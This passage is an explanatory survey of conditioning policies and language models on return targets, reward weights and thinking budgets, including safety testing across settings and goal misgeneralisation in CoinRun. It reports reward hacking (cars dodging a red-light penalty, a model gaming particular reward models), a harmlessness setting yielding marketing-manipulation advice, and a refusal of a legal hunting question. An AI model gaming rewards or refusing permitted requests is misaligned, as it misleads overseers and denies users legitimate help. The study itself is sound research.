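Rawat tested high targets in a simulated shop that had to sell 30 perishable items over 20 periods. The recorded prices came from a good but imperfect pricing rule with some random variation. Decision Transformer earned 96.3% of the optimal income, a simpler return-conditioned network earned 97.0%, and plain imitation earned 96.8%, so asking for a high return made almost no difference.

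When 90% of the recorded prices were random, both return-conditioned policies fell to about 86%, while imitation still earned at least 95%. Rawat suggests that the data had too little support for the high target. Customer demand was also random, so some of the loss may have come from imitating lucky sales, but the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

### Imitating success

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, offers a partial defence of these methods. Russo analyses policies that imitate the actions from successful episodes, where each episode either succeeds or fails. If $Q(s, a)$ is the recorded agent's probability of success after action $a$, and $V(s)$ is its average probability of success from state $s$, the new policy is

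$$\pi_+(a \mid s) = \pi_0(a \mid s)\,\frac{Q(s, a)}{V(s)}.$$

An action that succeeds twice as often as average therefore becomes twice as likely. Russo proves that this never lowers the probability of success, provided that the policy learns these proportions exactly. The relative improvement from each state is at least

$$\left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of } Q(s, a)}{\text{average of } Q(s, a)}\right)^2,$$

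with both quantities taken over the recorded agent's choices.

The improvement can be tiny. Suppose one action succeeds 49.5% of the time and another 50.5%, and the recorded agent chose them equally often. A new policy that imitates the successes picks the better action only 50.5% of the time, so its success rate rises from 50% to 50.005%. With enough data, it would be easy to identify the better action, and always choosing it would raise the rate to 50.5%. Imitation therefore achieves only 1% of the possible improvement. Russo describes this failure as excessive caution. An engineer can detect it without new trials by checking how little the policy has changed.

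The guarantee applies only when success matches what the user wants to maximise, so it does not contradict the gambling results. Russo shows that the user can meet this condition by rescaling the returns to lie between 0 and 1, then marking each episode as successful with a probability equal to its rescaled return.

In the example with A and B, −5 becomes 0, 5 becomes 2/3 and 10 becomes 1. A then succeeds two thirds of the time and B a fifth. If the recorded agent chose them equally often, the new policy picks A 77% of the time, and the average return rises from 1.5 to about 3.4. Winning gambles still count as successes, but B's losses now reduce its success rate.

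Counting only scores above a threshold as successes can work better or worse than rescaling the returns. Russo illustrates both cases with a choice between 100 actions. One averaged 0.9 and usually scored close to that, while the others averaged 0.5 but varied widely. A moderately high threshold distinguished the best action more sharply than the rescaled returns did. A threshold that was too high favoured the more variable actions, because they occasionally scored higher than the best one, and average performance fell below that of the recorded agent.

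Russo's argument supports imitating success as a way to improve a policy, but gives less support to using the target return as a control. The guarantee covers a method with one fixed definition of success, so the user has no number to adjust. If users can raise the threshold or request exact scores, they can again select for luck. The proof also assumes exact learning, so it doesn't guarantee that a network trained on limited data will improve.

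### Making simulated drivers safer or more reckless

*CtRL-Sim* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2024) used returns to control simulated traffic for testing self-driving cars. Its drivers learned from recordings of real traffic, whereas the Gigaflow drivers learned by self-play with reward weights as inputs. The researchers replayed the recordings in a simulator and gave each driver separate returns for reaching its goal, avoiding other vehicles and staying off the road's edge.

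Instead of asking the user for a score, the network predicts how likely each possible return is in the current situation. It then draws one at random and chooses an action to match. The user changes the odds of the draw with a number $\kappa$ for each of the three returns, a technique called exponential tilting:

$$p_\kappa(G \mid s) \propto p(G \mid s)\, e^{\kappa G}.$$

At $\kappa = 0$, the driver imitates the recorded traffic. Positive values favour high returns and negative values favour low ones. Suppose a driver has a 6% chance of a return of −1, for a collision, and otherwise gets 0. At $\kappa = -2$, the chance of drawing the collision return rises to 32%, and at $\kappa = 2$ it falls to 0.9%.

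Tilting reduces the problem of unattainable targets because it changes only the odds of returns to which the network already assigns some probability. The network also makes a new prediction at every step, so there is no fixed target that could become unattainable later. The table compares this approach with Decision Transformer, which the researchers gave a target of either the highest return in the data or the return that each recorded driver got. The last column shows the average distance between the simulated and recorded cars at the end of an eight-second scene.

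| Method | Reached goal | Collided | Left the road | Final distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer, highest return | 63.3% | 5.3% | 11.0% | 3.07 m |
| Decision Transformer, actual return | 77.5% | 5.3% | 11.9% | 1.58 m |
| CtRL-Sim, no tilt | 73.0% | 5.8% | 11.8% | 2.13 m |
| CtRL-Sim, tilt of 10 | 72.9% | 5.3% | 11.0% | 2.04 m |

With the highest return as its target, Decision Transformer was as safe as the tilted drivers but reached fewer goals. It did much better when the target was each driver's actual return, which nobody knows in advance outside a test. The choice of target therefore seems to have caused much of the difference.

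Rowe and colleagues then varied each tilt from −25 to 25. The numbers of collisions, road departures and goals reached changed fairly steadily in the expected directions. The original model had been trained on few crashes, which limited how recklessly it could drive, so the researchers trained it further on 3,500 simulated collision scenarios. This took 30 minutes on one graphics processor. At a tilt of −25, the retrained model had 2.1 times as many collisions as the original and left the road 1.8 times as often.

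They also tested how often these drivers collided with a car controlled by a separate planner in 1,000 scenes.

| Version | Tilt | Scenes with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −10 | 10.0% |
| Original | 10 | 8.7% |
| Further trained | −10 | 33.8% |
| Further trained | 10 | 18.5% |
| Further trained | 50 | 12.8% |

The extra training gave the user a much wider range of behaviour, but it also shifted the whole response curve. Even at a tilt of 50, the new version collided with the planner's car more often than the original did at −10. A setting that produced safe traffic before the extra training may therefore not do so afterwards.

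Tilting does not solve the problem of luck. In the choice between A and B, with equal numbers of each in the data, a tilt of 0.2 raises the average return from 1.5 to 2.2. A tilt of 0.5 lowers it to about zero, because the policy then usually draws a return of 10 and picks B. Similarly, a driver could learn to pull into small gaps if the recordings contained many cases where the other car happened to brake. The CtRL-Sim tests don't isolate this effect.

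In their later work on self-play, Rowe and Girgis used random reward weights instead of target returns. The drivers trained this way could practise reckless and cautious driving in simulation, whereas CtRL-Sim needed crash examples before it could produce many crashes.

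## Language models given reward weights or a thinking budget

A language model is also a policy, because it observes the text so far and chooses the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Late in training, developers commonly reward it with scores from reward models, networks that learn from human judgements to rate a response for a quality such as helpfulness or harmlessness. These two qualities can conflict, because refusing to answer is often the safest response and the least helpful one. Researchers have tried to let users set the balance, either by requesting scores, as with Decision Transformer, or by setting reward weights.

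### Requested scores and reward weights

In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) wrote the requested scores into the prompt. They rated every recorded response with the reward models, put the scores on a common scale, and added them to the response's prompt. They then trained the model to imitate each response given its prompt and scores. This took about a tenth of the computing time needed to train a separate model for each set of weights with reinforcement learning.

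Users are more likely to have priorities than scores in mind, so a formula turns their weights into requests. With two objectives, any objective with a weight of at least 0.5 gets a request for the highest score in the data. For a smaller weight $w$, the request is

$$R = r_{\min} + 2w\,(r_{\max} - r_{\min}),$$

where $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest scores in the data. If harmlessness scores run from −2 to 2, a weight of 0.2 becomes a request for −0.4. At equal weights, the formula requests the highest score on both objectives at once, although few recorded responses come close to that. Yang and colleagues therefore had the model answer such ambitious requests, rated its answers, and trained it further on those that scored well on at least one objective.

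In a test with a single reward, requesting a higher score produced responses that scored higher, and the researchers suggest that the model might even follow requests above the highest score in its data. But a high score from one reward model doesn't guarantee a good response. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) rescored responses from several methods with reward models not used in training. Their own method stayed ahead, but the results of Rewards-in-Context collapsed. This suggests that the Rewards-in-Context model had learned to score well on particular reward models rather than to be helpful or harmless.

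In 2024, Wang, Kidambi and colleagues introduced Conditional Language Policy, which uses reward weights instead of scores. It trains one model on many sets of weights and rewards each response with the matching weighted sum of rewards. According to *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), which adapts this kind of conditioning to a risk level, the method feeds the weights into the model's attention layers, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token.

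A user could type weights into the prompt of an ordinary model, but the model would not follow them precisely. *MATO* (2026) tested this with weights on helpfulness and humour, and the results were poorly spread across the possible trade-offs. Lee and colleagues found that a model trained with weights in its prompt covered four to five times the range of scores that the original model did with the same prompts. The test used a different pair of objectives from the training, so the model had learned something general about how to use the weights.

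### Which weights the model practises

Lee and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model, drawing new reward weights for each prompt. Each prompt began with an instruction that stated the weights, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful".

The first experiments used three fixed distributions for the weights. One favoured balanced requests, so a weight below 0.1 or above 0.9 came up only about once in 560 draws. Another favoured extreme requests, which made up 41% of its draws, and the third drew all weights equally often. The balanced distribution worked best of the three for harmlessness and helpfulness, but worst for humour and helpfulness, where the model produced a much narrower range of trade-offs. A designer therefore can't expect one distribution chosen in advance to suit every pair of objectives.

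They adjust the distribution during training. Before each update, the program tests the model on a small batch of prompts with different weights. It then shifts the distribution towards the weights that earned the lowest total reward, and trains the model on weights from the new distribution. The resulting model matched or beat the models trained with each of the three fixed distributions on both pairs of objectives. However, a weight can earn a low reward because its objective is hard to satisfy, and then extra training may not help much.

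Training took 9 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 102 hours for eleven separate models with fixed weights.

Lee and colleagues show how the finished model's answer to a question about which animals a person can hunt for fun changed with the weights. With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed deer, ducks and other game. With equal weights, it gave a similar list and advised the user to check local laws and get a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer. Many users would consider this refusal a fault, since hunting is often legal, but at that setting helpfulness adds nothing to the reward.

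### Requested weights and measured scores

*One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a model's scores followed the requested weights. Its method, MOC, also puts the weights in the prompt. Along with using the weighted reward, MOC penalizes the model when its average scores differ too much from the weights themselves, so each weight acts partly as a setpoint.

They ranked the responses by the balance between the two scores and compared this ranking with the order of the requested weights. The rank correlation was 1.00 for both pairs of objectives they tested, compared with 0.78 and 0.91 for Rewards-in-Context. However, rank correlation doesn't measure how far the scores moved, and the balance can be in the right order even when one of the scores moves the wrong way.

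Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, measured both the range and the direction of each score. Their method, LambdaMix, keeps the original model fixed and adds a small set of extra parameters, called an adapter, for each objective. The user's weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ determine how much of each adapter the model uses:

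$$W(\lambda) = W_0 + c\,(\lambda_1 \Delta W_1 + \lambda_2 \Delta W_2),$$

where $W_0$ holds the original parameters, $\Delta W_1$ and $\Delta W_2$ are the adapters and $c$ is a constant. Tcheng and Zhu scaled a learned change to a robot's network in a similar way, but only after training. LambdaMix also mixes the adapters during training, and it rewards each mixture according to the same weights.

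Karouzos and Aletras tested LambdaMix on 1,354 prompts at eleven settings, from no weight on helpfulness to all the weight on it. They compared it with other methods, including their own adaptation of MOC. The table gives results for Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters. The last column shows how often a score fell when its weight rose by one step.

| Method | Range of helpfulness scores | Range of harmlessness scores | Wrong-way steps out of 10 (helpfulness / harmlessness) |
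|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 1.93 | 1.98 | 1 / 0 |
| Weights in the prompt | 0.30 | 0.38 | 3 / 2 |
| MOC | 0.19 | 0.15 | 6 / 4 |
| Blend of two separately trained adapters | 0.51 | 0.73 | 3 / 1 |

An input with no effect would move behaviour in the wrong direction in about five steps out of ten by chance, so MOC's weights gave almost no control here. In the earlier study, MOC had a perfect rank correlation. Karouzos and Aletras used other models and a different training algorithm, which may have hurt MOC. Their results don't rule out putting weights in the prompt, since this method changed harmlessness by 1.21 points on a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 1.68 for LambdaMix.

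LambdaMix responded unevenly to changes in the weights. On the 9-billion-parameter model, raising the helpfulness weight from 0.4 to 0.5 increased helpfulness from 5.50 to 5.59 and lowered harmlessness from 8.62 to 8.49. Both changes were smaller than the average of about 0.2 per step, so the scores must have changed faster elsewhere in the sweep. The full sweep changed harmlessness by 4.9 points on Olmo 3 7B but by only 0.3 on Qwen3-4B, where three of the ten steps went the wrong way.

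Karouzos and Aletras also tested varying only part of the method during training. One version varied the mixture of adapters but always rewarded both objectives equally, so the model was not rewarded for behaving differently at different settings. The other varied the reward but always used an equal mixture, so the model was not trained on the range of mixtures that users would later choose from. In both cases, the ranges shrank to less than 0.2 points.

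### Extreme and unseen weights

In a second task, the models had to solve maths problems while following instructions about their answers, such as using at most 40 words. On Qwen3.6-27B, raising the weight on correct answers from 0 to 1 increased accuracy from 47% to 95%, while the share of instructions followed fell from 98% to about 75%. Accuracy never fell as the weight increased, and the share of instructions followed never rose. At a weight of 0, the model could still solve nearly half the problems.

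In a third task, the models rewrote online comments to hide clues about the writer, such as age or occupation, while keeping as much of the original wording as possible. With the larger model, five of the eleven settings gave identical scores. The researchers suggest that the model was already keeping nearly all the wording, so different settings led to the same rewrites.

LambdaMix had been trained on the extreme settings used in these tests. Training repeatedly cycled through four pairs of weights, including all the weight on one objective, all on the other, and an equal split. The weights started out balanced but moved quickly towards the extremes. By update 30 of 500, the schedule's formula already gives the two extreme pairs weights of 0.975 and 0.025. Weights such as 0.2 probably came up less often than the extremes.

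He and colleagues tested MOC on weights not used in training and found no obvious loss of performance. Training had included both extremes and every step of 0.1 between them, so all the new weights lay between weights used in training. The researchers describe this as a test of interpolation. Neither study tested a weight below 0 or above 1, although LambdaMix's formula accepts such weights.

### Asking for a number of tokens

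Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. Longer working tends to improve their answers to hard problems, but it costs more and takes more time. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a small reasoning model to work to a length that the user requests. They added an instruction such as "Think for 1000 tokens" to each maths problem, drawing the number at random between 100 and 4,000. The reward was

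$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - \alpha\,|n_{\text{requested}} - n_{\text{used}}|,$$

where the first term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ is 0.0003. The requested length is therefore a setpoint.

They then trained a second version, L1-Max, to treat the number as a maximum. Its reward is zero for a wrong answer. For a correct answer, it is

$$r = \mathrm{clip}\big(\alpha\,(n_{\text{requested}} - n_{\text{used}}) + 0.5,\ 0,\ 1\big),$$

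where clip replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. The table shows both rewards for a request of 1,000 tokens.

| Result | Reward for matching the length | Reward with the length as a maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 400 tokens | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 1 | 0.5 |
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Correct, 3,000 tokens | 0.4 | 0 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | 0 | 0 |

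The first version can sometimes earn more reward by exceeding the requested length. Suppose the request is for 1,000 tokens, and the model has a 20% chance of solving a hard problem at that length and a 90% chance in 3,000. Keeping to the request earns an average reward of 0.2, while using 3,000 tokens earns $0.9 - 0.0003 \times 2{,}000 = 0.3$. If the chance of solving it in 1,000 tokens were 40%, keeping to the request would earn more. A larger $\alpha$ would make the model follow the requested length more strictly but solve fewer hard problems.

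Aggarwal and Welleck tested the first version with requests for 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600 tokens. The table gives two measures of its error. The first compares the average length with the request, so answers that are too long can cancel out those that are too short. The second, the root-mean-square error, includes every answer's error and gives large errors more weight.

| Type of problem | Error in average length | Root-mean-square error | Root-mean-square error after 500 more training steps |
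|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 3% | 18% | 10% |
| General reasoning | 21% | 31% | 17% |
| General knowledge | 41% | 43% | 33% |

The 3% figure overstates how precise the control was for any single answer. The model was also much less accurate on problems unlike those in training, especially when users requested long working for general-knowledge questions, which gain little from it. The extra training improved precision everywhere but slightly reduced the share of problems solved at long lengths.

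All four requests were within the training range, so these results don't show whether the model would write 10,000 tokens if asked. Training also limited the combined length of prompt and answer to about 4,000 tokens.

Within the range, each doubling of the length raised the share of problems solved by a similar amount. In one example, the model had to find the largest value of an expression, which was 540. With 512 tokens, it chose a correct method but wrongly added 104,976 and 186,624 to get 391,600, and answered 625.6. With 3,600 tokens, it got the correct sum of 291,600, checked the square root and answered 540. Words associated with checking and self-correction were about twice as frequent in answers of 4,096 tokens as in answers of 512.

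### Budgets, cut-offs and effort levels

A program can also control how long a model reasons. In 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues introduced budget forcing, in which the program stops the model's reasoning when it reaches a limit. If the model starts to finish early, the program adds the word "Wait" to make it continue. The model never receives the limit as an input, so it doesn't need training to respond to a number.

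Like the cap on a simulated car's acceleration, a cut-off guarantees that the model stays within the limit, but it can interrupt the model in the middle of a calculation. When Aggarwal and Welleck applied budget forcing to the model they had built L1 from, its accuracy was 20 to 25 percentage points lower than L1's at 512 and 1,024 tokens. L1 had learned to plan shorter working, so it could usually reach an answer in time.

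The two methods can work together. A user with a hard limit of 2,000 tokens might ask a trained model for 1,500 and let the program stop it at 2,000. The cut-off enforces the limit but rarely interrupts the model's reasoning, provided the problems resemble those in training.

Developers have used L1's method in larger models. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes how the Korean company Naver trained its reasoning model with both of L1's rewards. The instruction gave a maximum of 1,024, 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 tokens. Naver trained the model for about 300 steps with the reward for matching that length, then for about 100 steps with the reward for staying below it. It used these five lengths instead of random ones to speed up learning. A request for 3,000 tokens needs its own test because it falls between two trained values.

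A developer who trains on a wider range of lengths may also need to lower $\alpha$ in L1's first reward. With $\alpha$ at 0.0003, a correct answer that misses the requested length by more than 3,333 tokens earns less than a wrong answer of exactly the right length. Misses that large were possible only near the ends of L1's training range, but they would be common with requests of up to 16,384 tokens.

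Many commercial models let users choose a named effort level, such as low, medium or high, instead of a number of tokens. Like a reward weight, a named level is harder to check than a setpoint. Users also can't tell from the name whether the model has learned to work differently at that level or a program cuts it off sooner. One clue is whether short answers at the low level reach a conclusion or stop partway through.

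### Why one safety test is not enough

Karouzos and Aletras warn that users could lower the weight on harmlessness and get more harmful responses. They recommend that developers test the available settings for harmful outputs before release and restrict them where necessary.

Testing only the two extremes could miss the worst setting. The researchers asked LambdaMix about manipulation techniques in marketing at three settings of its reward weights. With no weight on helpfulness, it declined, offered ethical strategies instead, and scored 10.6 for harmlessness. With equal weights, it explained how to create a sense of scarcity and scored 5.8, the lowest of the three. With all the weight on helpfulness, it explained a pricing trick and scored 7.8. Averaged over all 1,354 prompts, however, this model's harmlessness never rose as the weight on helpfulness increased, so a smooth average can hide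 individual prompts on which an intermediate setting is the least safe.

Effort settings raise similar problems, even though they don't include a weight on harmlessness. A model with a small thinking budget has less room to check its work and might fail to notice that a request is dangerous. With a large budget, it can solve harder problems, which may include harmful tasks that it couldn't complete at low effort. Tests run only at low effort could therefore underestimate what the model can do with a larger budget, and tests run only at high effort could overestimate how carefully it behaves with a smaller one. These differences are expected rather than measured, and their direction may vary between models and types of request.

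L1's rewards depend only on correctness and length. Training with them could change how a model handles dangerous requests without affecting its reward, so safety results from before this training may no longer apply. L1's length errors on unfamiliar problems also suggest that the model may think for much more or less time than the setting implies when it receives requests about weapons or self-harm, which are unlike maths problems. Testers should therefore record how many tokens the model used as well as the level they selected.

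The number of tests needed grows quickly as users are given more settings. If a model gives no harmful answers to 1,000 randomly chosen prompts, testers can be about 95% confident that its failure rate on such prompts is below 0.3%, but only at the setting they used. Testing five effort levels to the same standard would take 5,000 answers. If users could also choose among eleven reward weights, testing every combination would take 55,000. A developer can reduce this work by offering fewer settings, or by testing all of them briefly and then concentrating on those that produced the most harmful answers.

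## When an agent learns a different meaning for its input

Suppose a designer trains a simulated driver whose control input is its aggressiveness, but always gives high settings to small cars and low settings to trucks. The driver observes its vehicle's size, as Gigaflow's policy does. It could learn to accept short gaps in traffic when the setting is high, or it could learn to accept them when the vehicle is small. Both rules produce the same driving and earn the same reward in every training episode. This is an identification problem, because the training experience doesn't show which rule the designer intended.

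The table gives the shortest gap that such a driver might accept under three possible rules.

| Vehicle and setting | In training? | Follows the setting | Follows the vehicle's size | Averages the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small car, aggressive | Yes | 2 s | 2 s | 2 s |
| Truck, cautious | Yes | 5 s | 5 s | 5 s |
| Truck, aggressive | No | 2 s | 5 s | 3.5 s |
| Small car, cautious | No | 5 s | 2 s | 3.5 s |

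Testing only the training combinations would show gaps shrinking as aggressiveness rose, whichever rule the policy had learned. The rules produce different gaps only when someone sets a truck to aggressive or a small car to cautious. The small car is the more dangerous case, because a passenger who asked for caution could get 2-second gaps.

In training, Sony's racing agent had the same margins as its opponents, so it could have judged how much room to leave partly from how they drove. It still responded to its own margins in the tests, so it had learned to use this input at least in part.

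### Inputs that repeat what the agent can see

A policy that follows the vehicle's size and ignores its setting does no worse in training. The best evidence about ignored inputs comes from robot arms that receive written instructions and camera images. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained one model with instructions and images and another with images alone, then compared them on four groups of simulated tasks.

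| Group of tasks | Tasks per scene | Success without instructions | Success with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | One | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| Object | One | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Long | One | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| Goal | Several | 9.8% | 97.4% |

When each scene went with a single task, the images were nearly enough for a model to do without instructions. This doesn't show that a model trained with instructions ignores them. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, tested this by giving trained models an empty instruction. The success rate of one model, OpenVLA-OFT, fell from 99.2% to 96.0% on the Object tasks and from 98.8% to 12.0% on the Goal tasks.

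Redundancy doesn't always have such a strong effect. Another model, X-VLA, fell from 98.8% to 60.0% on the Object tasks. Some of this drop may have occurred because an empty instruction is itself unfamiliar to the model.

Grant and colleagues also found that all five instruction-following models they studied encoded the instruction internally, even when it had little effect on the robot's movements. Finding a setting's value inside a network therefore doesn't prove that the setting controls behaviour.

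Lian and colleagues explain the problem with a bound from information theory. For a setting $w$, an observation $o$ and an action $a$, it is

$$I(a; w \mid o) \le H(w \mid o).$$

The left side measures how much the setting helps to predict the action once the observation is known. The right side measures how uncertain the setting remains once the observation is known. If the observation reveals the setting completely, both sides are zero.

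Suppose the vehicle's size predicts which of two settings is in use correctly in 99% of episodes. The remaining uncertainty about the setting is then about 0.056 nats, compared with 0.69 for a fair coin flip. *APT* (2026) uses the same bound to show that ignoring the extra input raises the loss of a policy trained by imitation by at most this amount. It also argues that training is biased towards a policy that doesn't use the input, because such a policy is simpler.

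In reinforcement learning, the amount an agent loses by ignoring a setting depends on the reward. If 1% of episodes have an unusual combination and the agent loses 2 points in each by ignoring the setting, the average loss is 0.02 points per episode. With a much larger penalty in those episodes, the policy could still learn to use the setting.

A redundant input already affects the reward, unlike the yield lines that the Tartu policy ignored, so the designer has to change which input combinations the policy is trained on.

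An input may also lose influence if it only occasionally helps to choose an action. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (Zhou, Dong and Kao, 2026) studies policies trained on recorded behaviour to reach goals at various distances. A distant goal reveals little about the next move. For example, a robot can place three objects in up to six orders and finish with the same arrangement.

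They then gave the finished policies a series of nearby goals. Policies trained by imitation did much worse at reaching these if their training had included more distant goals. Policies trained by reinforcement learning were less affected. In both cases, training on distant goals made actions less sensitive to small changes in the goal and more sensitive to the current state.

A reward weight for red lights might have a similar problem, because it hardly matters away from traffic lights. Training drivers near junctions more often could give them more practice at using it.

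### Drawing inputs independently

The simplest remedy is to sample the setting independently of everything else the policy observes. If trucks are as likely to be aggressive as cautious, the vehicle's size doesn't help to predict the setting. A policy that follows size then drives in the wrong style half the time and loses reward, so it has to use the number.

Designers may not notice every link between a setting and the observations. They could look for links by training a small network to predict the setting from the first observation of each episode. If its predictions are better than chance, the observation contains information about the setting.

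Even if the draws are independent, the setting can become correlated with what the agent observes during an episode. An aggressive driver soon travels faster than a cautious one, so its speed indicates its setting. The policy could learn to maintain its current speed and use the setting only at the start. A user who changed the setting halfway through a drive would then see little effect.

Changing the setting within training episodes, as Margolis and Agrawal did, weakens this link. But the Tetris and Horizon agents responded to mid-episode changes without such training, so a policy doesn't always learn this shortcut.

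Full independence can be wasteful, as with Sony's 18 fighting styles, or impossible, as with a robot's fastest speeds and turns. But a designer may need only enough unusual combinations to make an agent earn less reward when it follows the wrong rule.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* how an agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. They used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left of a level and must get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else.

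The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, with the coin always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally went past the coin to the end of the level.

They called this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. They distinguished it from a loss of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck and reaches neither the coin nor the end. Goal misgeneralisation could be more dangerous because the agent can use its skills to pursue the wrong goal.

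The two failures would also look different on the road. A truck that lost its competence at an unfamiliar setting might swerve or stall, which a tester would notice. A truck that followed its size instead of its setting would drive smoothly but with the wrong amount of caution. Neither failure is reward hacking, which is what the Tartu cars did when they drove around the red-light line and avoided the penalty as the designers had written it. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, missed out on its reward.

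A success rate alone can hide goal misgeneralisation. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* experiment and found that their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. But a program that chose randomly between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right got it in 55.50%, because the coin was often on the way. The researchers also saw the trained agent jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was in plain view behind it.

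Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, which estimated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it. Their agent missed it less often, so the coin may have influenced its behaviour.

They also tested whether the agent had learned to go to the wall or simply to go right, by letting it pass through the wall at the end of the level. It kept going right all 114 times it got there, but its value estimates were highest just before the wall. The policy and the value estimate had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin. Similarly, a value estimate that responds correctly to a control input would not prove that the policy does too.

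Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins in the rightmost 20% of the level could cope with coins placed anywhere.

The wrong goal was harder to remove in another of Langosco and colleagues' games, in which a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, the mouse learned to go to that corner. Placing the cheese at random in a small region around the corner helped, but the mouse still used the location as a guide until the region was quite large. A designer therefore can't assume that making 2% of the training combinations unusual will be enough for every input.

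### Predicting what an agent will pursue

When several goals fit an agent's training experience, the one it learns depends partly on what its network learns most easily. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to use an agent's training history to predict which goal it would learn. They trained 298 agents to find objects in small mazes. Each object had a colour and a shape, such as a red cross. Some agents trained on one goal and others on two in succession, for 3 million steps per goal. Some mazes also contained a second object that gave no reward.

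The researchers then placed two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They tested 276 pairs, with 100 episodes per pair for each agent. Training had never specified what to do with most of these pairs, but the agents' choices were fairly consistent. The researchers used three quarters of each agent's pairs to give every object a score. Among the remaining pairs that weren't close to a tie, the scores predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.7% of cases.

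Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, and crosses had the strongest influence. An agent trained on a red cross mostly pursued other crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mostly pursued other red objects. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second.

To predict the choices, Brown and Young built a model with three parts:

1. Each colour and shape has a value, and an object's value is the sum of the two.
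2. Each training stage moves the value of its goal towards a fixed level. The change also affects other objects, depending on how strongly the network responds to each feature and which features it confuses.
3. The values determine the probability of each choice. If the objects have values $v_a$ and $v_b$, the agent reaches the first with probability

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{v_a}}{e^{v_a} + e^{v_b} + 1},$$

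where the 1 represents the possibility of reaching neither.

With the published parameters, an agent trained only on red crosses should give a blue cross a value of 0.57 and a red diamond a value of −0.94. If both are in the maze, the model predicts the agent will reach the blue cross first 56% of the time, the red diamond first 12%, and neither 32%.

The model also explains why earlier training can interfere with later training. An agent that first learns to pursue red diamonds already gives some value to red when it starts training on red crosses. The value of a red cross then needs to rise only about half as much as it would in a new agent, so the agent learns less about crosses. Brown and Young observed this effect in their agents.

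They tested the model on training histories they had not used to fit it. The table gives the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and actual choices, where zero means a perfect match.

| Prediction method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 |
| Model using only the last training stage | 0.207 |
| Model using all stages but ignoring their order | 0.155 |
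| Full model | 0.153 |

The earlier stage clearly helped to predict the agents' behaviour, but knowing the order of the stages added almost nothing. The full model correctly predicted the more frequently chosen object 87.7% of the time, or 79.0% when the researchers left out the possibility of reaching neither. Both figures come from the data used to fit the model and exclude near-ties, so they may overstate its accuracy on new agents.

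All the agents used the same kind of network in simple mazes, and the researchers trained only one agent for each history. The results still suggest a risk for designers who add a control input to an existing policy. If a driving agent has already learned to associate trucks with caution, that habit could persist after the designer begins to vary the input independently of trucks.

### Training that spoils behaviour under another label

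Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, showed that training on one input value can destroy good behaviour at another, even when the task is identical. They gave a small language model multiple-choice questions labelled as belonging to distribution A or distribution B, with the same questions under both labels.

First, they trained the model to imitate two characters. Alice answered correctly under label A and refused under label B, while Bob did the opposite. The finished model responded as each character about half the time and began every response with that character's name.

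They then used reinforcement learning on questions with label A only, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy under label A rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy under label B fell from 40% to zero. When they trained a copy on label B instead, the results reversed.

To see why, let $p$ be the probability that the model responds as Alice, and suppose that each character gets 60% of questions right when it doesn't refuse. The model's accuracy is then

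$$\text{accuracy under A} = 0.6p, \qquad \text{accuracy under B} = 0.6(1 - p).$$

Training on label A can double the reward by raising $p$ from 0.5 to 1, without teaching the model anything new about the questions. This also removes Bob, the only character that answered under label B. Barzdukas and colleagues call this process policy selection. They prove that, for a fixed set of component policies, reinforcement learning gradually eliminates any that earn less than the best one.

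The real accuracy started at 40% instead of 30%, probably because the tests always used the model's most likely response. In a preliminary test that sampled responses at random, accuracy under label A rose from 30% to 60%, matching the calculation.

The researchers extended the experiment to six labels and 20 characters, each answering under three labels and refusing under the other three. After training on labels A, D and F, the model answered only under those three. In another version, the labels were years. Training on 2025 and then on 2026 improved accuracy for each year in turn, but accuracy for 2027 stayed at zero. The researchers had given the model no character that answered questions for 2027, so training could not select one.

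Barzdukas and colleagues acknowledge that their construction is artificial and may not closely resemble natural failures. They present it as proof that training can succeed on one set of tasks while performance on another collapses. They deliberately taught the model to link answering under one label with refusing under the other. An ordinary model might not have this link, so training under label A could also improve its answers under label B.

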